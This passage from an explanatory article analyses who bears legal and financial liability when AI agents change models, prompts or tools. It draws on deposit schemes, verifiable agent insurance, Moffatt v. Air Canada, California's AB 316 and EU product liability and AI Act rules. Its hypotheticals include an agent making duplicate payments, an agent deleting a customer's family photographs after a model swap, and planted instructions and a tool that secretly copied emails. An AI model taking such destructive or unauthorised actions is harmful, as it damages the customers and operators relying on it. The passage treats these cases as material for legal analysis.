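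*AgentValve* (2026) points out another danger, which is that a reputation score doesn't limit how much money a buyer puts at risk. The paper proposes limiting the influence of fake identities according to how much trust honest agents have extended to the part of the network that contains them, so creating more fake identities there wouldn't raise the limit.

### Deposits and the temptation to cheat

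Hu and colleagues concede that a large enough deposit could make fake identities uneconomical, but they regard this as economic regulation, not reputation. The distinction matters little to a customer if the deposit gives the operator a reason to behave well.

Gatta and colleagues model the choice facing whoever controls an agent. A better reputation brings in more business, which makes it worth protecting, but it also increases the amount the controller could steal. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 euros a month. Its operator could take 40,000 euros, would give up a fee of 2,000, and would need 3,000 to start again under a new name. Leaving out the cost of honest work and of tying up a deposit, the immediate gain is:

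```
40,000 - 2,000 - 3,000 = 35,000 euros
```

If the new agent needed a year to win back its customers, the operator would lose at most another 24,000 euros in fees, so cheating would still pay. A deposit of 35,000 euros would remove the immediate gain from cheating. If the agent's reputation doubled its business, the deposit would have to be 73,000 euros. In the model, however, deposits also tie up honest operators' money and can reduce what they spend on quality.

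A deposit is useful only if someone can decide fairly when the operator should lose it. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built a system that does this for promises a computer can check (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, 2026). The invoice agent's operator might promise that the agent will never pay the same invoice number twice, and deposit money in a blockchain program to back that promise. The agent's software records each tool call and sends the customer signed hashes of the records. A customer who finds a duplicate payment files a claim and deposits a smaller sum, which discourages baseless claims. An independent verifier checks the records. If the verifier finds a violation, or the operator fails to produce the records within three days, the customer receives a fixed payment.

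The promise concerns the agent's conduct, so it still applies after the model changes. In tests on three sets of tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the others. On customer-service tasks, it detected a violation in only 16% to 19% of such runs, because customers often gave their permission in ordinary conversation. When agents had to record such details in a structured form, overall detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%. Recording a session cost less than one cent in blockchain fees.

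These results assume that the operator installs the recording software correctly. The system also can't enforce promises that need interpretation, such as treating suppliers fairly.

Swapping the model could leave the deposit too small, because a new model may break the same promise to many customers at once. The system reserves money for claims in the order customers file them. If the deposit covered ten payments and the new model made duplicate payments in fifty sessions, forty customers would have to wait for the operator to add money. Hua and colleagues haven't worked out how large deposits should be, and Hu and colleagues note that insurers don't yet have the methods to price such risks.

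A dishonest operator could also cause violations in its own sessions and collect the payments, emptying the deposit before customers made their claims. Hua and colleagues say this would work only once, because everyone could see the empty deposit and the operator would lose its reputation. Losing its reputation is a weak deterrent if the operator can easily start again under another name.

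## Who answers in law when a changed agent does harm

If an operator's deposit is empty, a customer may have to go to court. A court can't order an agent to pay, because an agent has no legal personhood and owns nothing. The customer must sue a person or organisation, such as the operator, the vendor that sold the agent, the model provider or the maker of a tool. Swapping the model doesn't usually release the operator from liability, but it can add another defendant and make it harder to prove what went wrong.

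### Why the operator usually answers first

American contract law had rules for automated dealings long before language models. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act covers "electronic agents", programs that act or respond without a person reviewing each step, such as a bookshop's website that confirms orders. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody at either company knew about it. The intention that contract law requires comes from the people who programmed and used the machines.

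The official comments of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws call an electronic agent "a tool" of the person who employs it. Whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. The Conference also foresaw programs that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to account for them. It didn't say how, so a company could still argue that its agent is no longer a mere tool.

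Credentials help to prove who acted. Under the model law, a court can accept any evidence that an order came from a particular person or company, including a security procedure such as a code or a pair of cryptographic keys. Suppose the invoice agent orders 1,000 boxes of paper from an American supplier the day after its model changes. A valid signature is good evidence that the order came from the company, and the change does not weaken that evidence. The company could try to prove forgery or a break-in, but a new model in its own agent does not count as either.

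The company may have needed only 100 boxes. The model law lets individuals cancel some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, but it doesn't cover mistakes by the program itself. If the two companies had agreed on a procedure for catching errors in their messages, and only the supplier failed to follow it, the company might be able to cancel the order. Otherwise the contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply. A company that expects to change models should therefore agree on such a procedure with its suppliers beforehand.

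Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied similar reasoning to information from a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after the journey. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers replied that this would in effect make the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

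To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers decided the case without knowing. Changing the chatbot's model would probably not have changed who was responsible, but a company that installed a new model without testing its answers might find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

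Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision in that case as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that spent money.

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as Assembly Bill 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, and offer evidence that someone else was partly at fault. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*.

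In California, the company could not excuse a harmful payment by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. It could show that the provider had changed the model without notice, which might reduce its share of the blame, but a court could decide that anyone who uses an alias should expect the model to change. The rule only removes a defence, so the claimant still has to establish a ground for compensation, such as negligence.

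### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products that businesses place on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. A correction in May 2026 moved the start one day earlier because the original text left products that first went on sale on 9 December covered by neither directive.

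Under the directive, software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, AI system providers are among the developers who count as manufacturers. A business that develops software for its own use is also a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

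These rules would not help the company recover 4,800 euros from a duplicate payment. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property people use only for work, data they use even partly for work, and purely financial losses.

Suppose instead that a vendor sells a household version of the invoice agent, which pays bills and files documents. After a model change, the agent deletes a customer's family photographs, and the customer has no backup. The customer could claim the cost of recovering them, and compensation for distress if national law allows it. The claim would depend on whether the agent was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The vendor couldn't escape liability merely by listing this danger in the instructions, or by arguing that the agent had learned to behave unexpectedly.

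A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a connected digital service within its control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or allows another business to supply them. A rented model seems to fit the directive's definition of a "related service", because the household agent could not work without it. If the vendor built the agent around a provider's alias, later versions of the model would probably be within the vendor's control even though the provider chose them. No court has applied the directive yet, so this reading is untested.

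Someone else can become the manufacturer if they substantially modify the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service. If product safety law defines a substantial modification for that type of product, courts use that definition. Otherwise, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of a hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

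A shop that installed a cheaper model in the household agent and resold the agent could meet this test. It would then be liable as a manufacturer unless it proved that the defect lay in a part its change had not affected. That would be hard to prove after a model swap, since the model influences almost everything an agent does.

A substantial modification also makes the product legally new. If the vendor sold the household agent in November 2026 and substantially modified it through an update in January 2027, the new rules would probably apply to the updated version. The final deadline for claims, normally ten years, would restart from the update. Within that period, people have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

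### Evidence and presumptions

The customer must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the photographs are gone and the vendor has the logs. Once the customer shows that the claim is plausible, European Union law requires national courts to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the vendor to compile information into a new document or present it in a form the customer can understand.

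The court presumes that the product was defective if the vendor refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The last condition could apply to a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires. The vendor can try to disprove the presumption.

A further presumption applies when a case is too technically complex to prove in the usual way. The customer then has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage, depending on which point is hard to prove. The customer doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. For example, records of a sharp rise in deletions on the day an alias moved might be enough, even if nobody could explain why the new model deleted more files.

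The disclosure rules cover evidence held by the defendant and leave disclosure by third parties to national law. If the vendor rents its model and the customer sues only the vendor, the model provider's records of which version answered may stay out of reach. The vendor may no longer have its own logs either, because the EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months and a claim can arrive years after that. Losing the logs in good faith might not count as a refusal to disclose evidence, but it would leave the vendor with little evidence to disprove a presumption.

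### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly sets safety duties, while other laws deal with compensation. Its rules on modifications can determine who has to ensure that a changed agent is safe. These rules apply from December 2027 to high-risk systems, such as an agent that ranks job applicants.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a later change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. If another business makes such a change, it becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes over the provider's duties.

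A business can also become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any code. If a company licenses a general-purpose assistant and builds a tool that uses it to filter CVs into a shortlist, the company becomes the provider because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. The position is less clear if staff use the assistant only to summarise CVs before ranking the candidates themselves. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of AI into providers.

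Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system isn't substantial if the provider settled it in advance, assessed it and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the change plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices. A vendor that replaces one model with another might not be able to rely on this exception, because replacement isn't continuous learning. The vendor could still argue that it planned for the replacement in the original assessment, which would take the replacement outside the basic definition of a substantial change.

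The scope of the first assessment therefore matters, and Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write it. A vendor that wrote "the model may change" would have foreseen a swap only in the loosest sense. An assessment that named the acceptable models and set a minimum accuracy for them would give an authority something to check. Under the EU's general guidance on products, a new assessment need not repeat tests on parts that a modification doesn't affect. A vendor that replaced the model could rarely take full advantage of this, as with the household agent.

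Schnurr discusses a vendor that installs a new general-purpose model in a recruitment system and significantly changes its accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial change depends on whether it was anticipated in the first assessment. New tools, weaker safeguards, different human oversight, and system prompts that enable new abilities might also count. The European Commission's AI Office is preparing guidance, and Schnurr recommends that it include examples of changes that do and do not qualify.

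Many small changes could also add up to a large one. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic review of whether a series of minor updates has become substantial as a whole, but notes that this would raise compliance costs. A review would partly address what Zhang and Zhang call compositional drift, but only after the changes had taken effect.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026. Under the wording the European Union adopted for Article 25, a business that loses its status as provider must still help its successor. Where relevant, it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

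The amended article also requires suppliers of components, including AI models, to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. The agreement must set out the information, access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A recruitment vendor could use it to ask for notice before a supplier points a model alias to a new version. The article doesn't specifically require such notice, and Schnurr finds no apparent direct duty on a business that modifies a system to tell the original provider. Without an agreement, either party could learn of the other's changes too late.

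### Five changes to the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent has paid supplier 207 twice. Most legal systems require someone who receives money by mistake to return it, so the company's simplest claim is against the supplier, whichever model made the payment. It is harder to say whether the company can recover the 4,800 euros from somebody else if the supplier has gone bankrupt. The table sets out the company's position after each of five changes, assuming it built the agent itself on a rented model.

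| Change | Who controlled it | Who could have known | Possible claim for the 4,800 euros | What the company must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider moves an alias | The provider, although the company chose to use an alias | The provider; the company, if it read the changelog | Breach of contract by the provider | A promise that the provider broke, and that the new version caused the payment |
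| The company picks a cheaper model | The company | The company | Usually none, unless the provider misdescribed the model | A false description that the company relied on |
| The company edits the prompt | The company | The company | None against the provider for the edit itself | Not applicable |
| A tool maker alters a tool | The tool maker | The tool maker; the company, if it compared versions | Breach of contract or negligence by the tool maker | That the new version caused the payment, and that the tool maker broke a promise or a duty of care |
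| An outside firm changes its sub-agent | The firm | Usually only the firm | Breach of contract by the firm | What the firm changed, which term it broke, and that the change caused the payment |

The company's claim over an alias is weak if the provider openly reserved the right to point it to a different model version. The company would have a better case if it had chosen a snapshot and the provider had changed the weights despite a promise not to, such as Anthropic's. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the request router or safety classifiers, so a change to those might not be a breach. Proving causation is another obstacle, because reruns might show only that the new version was more likely to make the mistake.

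The owner of the lost photographs would be in a stronger position after an alias moved. The household agent's vendor would probably be liable for the defective product, and the model's provider could also be liable if the model was defective. The provider could avoid liability by proving that the vendor's design or instructions caused the problem, such as a prompt telling the model to delete similar files without asking. If both were liable, the owner could claim the full amount from either, and the two companies could settle their shares afterwards.

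The AI Act's answer is less clear for a recruitment agent that uses the alias. The model provider made the change but may not know that the recruitment agent exists, and the vendor may not know that the model changed. Schnurr says the relationship between changes to a general-purpose model and the high-risk systems built on it is an open question.

A company that switches its agent to a cheaper model can't blame the agent for that choice. An outsider harmed by the change might sue the company for negligence, and would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, failed to act carefully, and caused the harm. Having tested the new model on old invoices, reminder letters and planted instructions would help the company defend itself. A low price alone wouldn't prove carelessness, but putting an untested model in an agent authorized to make payments could be strong evidence of it.

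When a vendor's product offers a menu of models, it is less certain who controls the choice. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer doesn't consent to another company's component merely by making it technically possible to connect one, but a vendor that lists a model in its own menu has arguably done more than that. An operator that substantially changed the product by using an unlisted model would be more likely to take on the manufacturer's responsibilities.

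An edited prompt is usually easier to trace if the company kept the old text. A small edit can still have large legal consequences. If somebody adds "also rank these applicants" to a general assistant's prompt, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system, which would not happen if they only corrected a supplier's address.

The company might not have authorised the edit, as xAI said of the change to Grok's prompt. National law could treat an employee's misuse of access differently from an outsider's break-in. But under the EU directive, an outsider's part in the damage doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective. If a security weakness let a stranger rewrite the household agent's prompt, the vendor could not reduce the customer's compensation by blaming the stranger.

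Liability for an altered tool may depend on who made it part of the agent. In an example from the European Union, a manufacturer advertises its television with a video app that the buyer downloads from another company. The television manufacturer and the app's manufacturer are both liable for a defect in the app. A vendor that advertises the household agent with a particular filing tool would be in a similar position to the television manufacturer. If the customer found the tool elsewhere, the vendor would probably not be liable for it, and the customer would have to sue the tool's manufacturer.

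That manufacturer might be a volunteer who shares open-source code for free and falls outside the directive. A vendor that builds such code into a commercial agent is liable for defects in the code. The directive doesn't compensate people for data leaks, so it would not cover a tool that secretly copied emails, as postmark-mcp did. The people affected would need to use data protection law or another claim.

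When an outside firm runs the sub-agent, the company may have no direct evidence of the change. If the firm's contract requires it to name the model and keep logs, the company can compare the records from before and after the payment. Otherwise the company may have to ask a court for the records, under whatever disclosure rules apply to a dispute between businesses.

Changing one system in a chain can also cause harm through another system that nobody changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds. Under a plan settled in advance, the first system's provider recalibrates it on more recent patients, which improves its accuracy. The alarm system may then perform worse because its tests used the old scores. The combination may be more dangerous even though neither system has necessarily undergone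 a substantial modification.

According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to connected agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A business then couldn't avoid the rules by dividing recruitment among several agents. This extension doesn't settle which business is responsible when one agent changes. Schnurr sees a similar gap when a general-purpose agent enters a high-risk area on its own, because Article 25 ties responsibility to someone's decision to change the system or its purpose.

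### How contracts divide the risk

When one business wants another to pay for harm caused by a swap, their contract will decide much of the dispute. Providers' retirement policies show which changes customers can expect to hear about. For example, Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That would give the customer time to test a replacement, but the notice includes no promise to pay for the replacement's mistakes. A promise to keep a snapshot unchanged is more useful, because the customer could point to a specific breach if the provider changed it.

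Even a clear breach might not bring full compensation. Business software contracts often limit a supplier's liability to the fees a customer has paid over a set period. If the company had paid 600 euros for the model in that period, it would still bear 4,200 of the 4,800 euros. A large customer might negotiate a higher limit, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms or choose another provider.

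The company could ask for contract terms that cover swaps. A provider could promise to give notice before changing a model, keep the old version available for replay, and disclose which version answered a disputed request. An outside firm running a sub-agent could agree to use only approved models and to cover losses caused by any other model. These terms would make the company's case easier to prove, although a promise to cover losses is worth little if the firm has no money or insurance.

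Contracts have less effect on an injured consumer's rights. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use contract terms to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. The household agent's vendor therefore could not rely on a clause saying that models may change at any time. After compensating the customer, the vendor could seek a contribution from the model provider if national law and their contract allow it.

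A special rule lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree not to seek repayment from that company if the software causes damage. Such an agreement could protect a two-person company that makes a filing tool from a repayment bill that would bankrupt it. The injured customer could still claim against either business, so the agreement affects only how the two share the cost.

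### Where the loss should fall

One view is that the operator should pay. The American model law's drafters justified this by comparing electronic agents to tools, and the decision against Air Canada gives it some support. The operator chose to use an agent, benefits from its work, and can limit what it does. A supplier also knows which company it dealt with but may not know who made the model. An operator can't prevent a change it doesn't know about, but that is a better argument for letting it recover money from the provider than for leaving the supplier unpaid, since the supplier knew even less about the change.

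EU lawmakers place more of the burden on manufacturers. In the directive's recitals, they call liability without fault the "sole means of adequately addressing" the fair sharing of risk from modern technology. A manufacturer can test a product before sale and spread the cost of accidents across many customers. The provider of a general-purpose model, however, doesn't choose the agent's payment limit, prompt or tools. Schnurr notes that a provider with many API customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor how they all use its system. If the provider were liable for every harmful action, it would have to pay for risks that operators had created.

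Dividing the loss according to control avoids some of this unfairness. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, which would make them liable without proof of fault. Under Parliament's proposal, operators included businesses that continuously supplied essential support for a system, which could cover a model provider. If a system had several operators, they would have been jointly liable to the victim and would then have divided the cost according to how much control each had over the risk. California's rule also lets defendants present evidence about other people's share of the fault, but it doesn't itself decide how to divide the loss.

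Control can be hard to establish after an agent changes. If the provider pointed a model alias at a new model on Monday and the company edited its prompt on Tuesday, each could blame the other for a harmful payment on Wednesday. Under joint liability, the victim would not have to settle that dispute. The businesses would still need good records to settle it between themselves, and one with poor records might pay more than its fair share.

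The Parliament also wanted compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. Insurance would help a victim even if the operator and every other responsible business had gone bankrupt, which joint liability can't do. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of the AI liability directive it proposed in 2022, and withdrew that proposal in 2025. Under the product liability directive, countries may set up compensation schemes for victims who can't recover their losses, and the Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

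Hu and colleagues object that insurers don't yet have the methods to price such risks, and this objection is especially strong for agents that change. An insurer might set a premium after testing one model, and the operator could switch to a worse one the next day. The insurer could require notice of every change, but an operator can't report a change that its provider keeps secret. If the policy excluded unreported changes, the victim could be left without compensation when the operator had no warning of the change.
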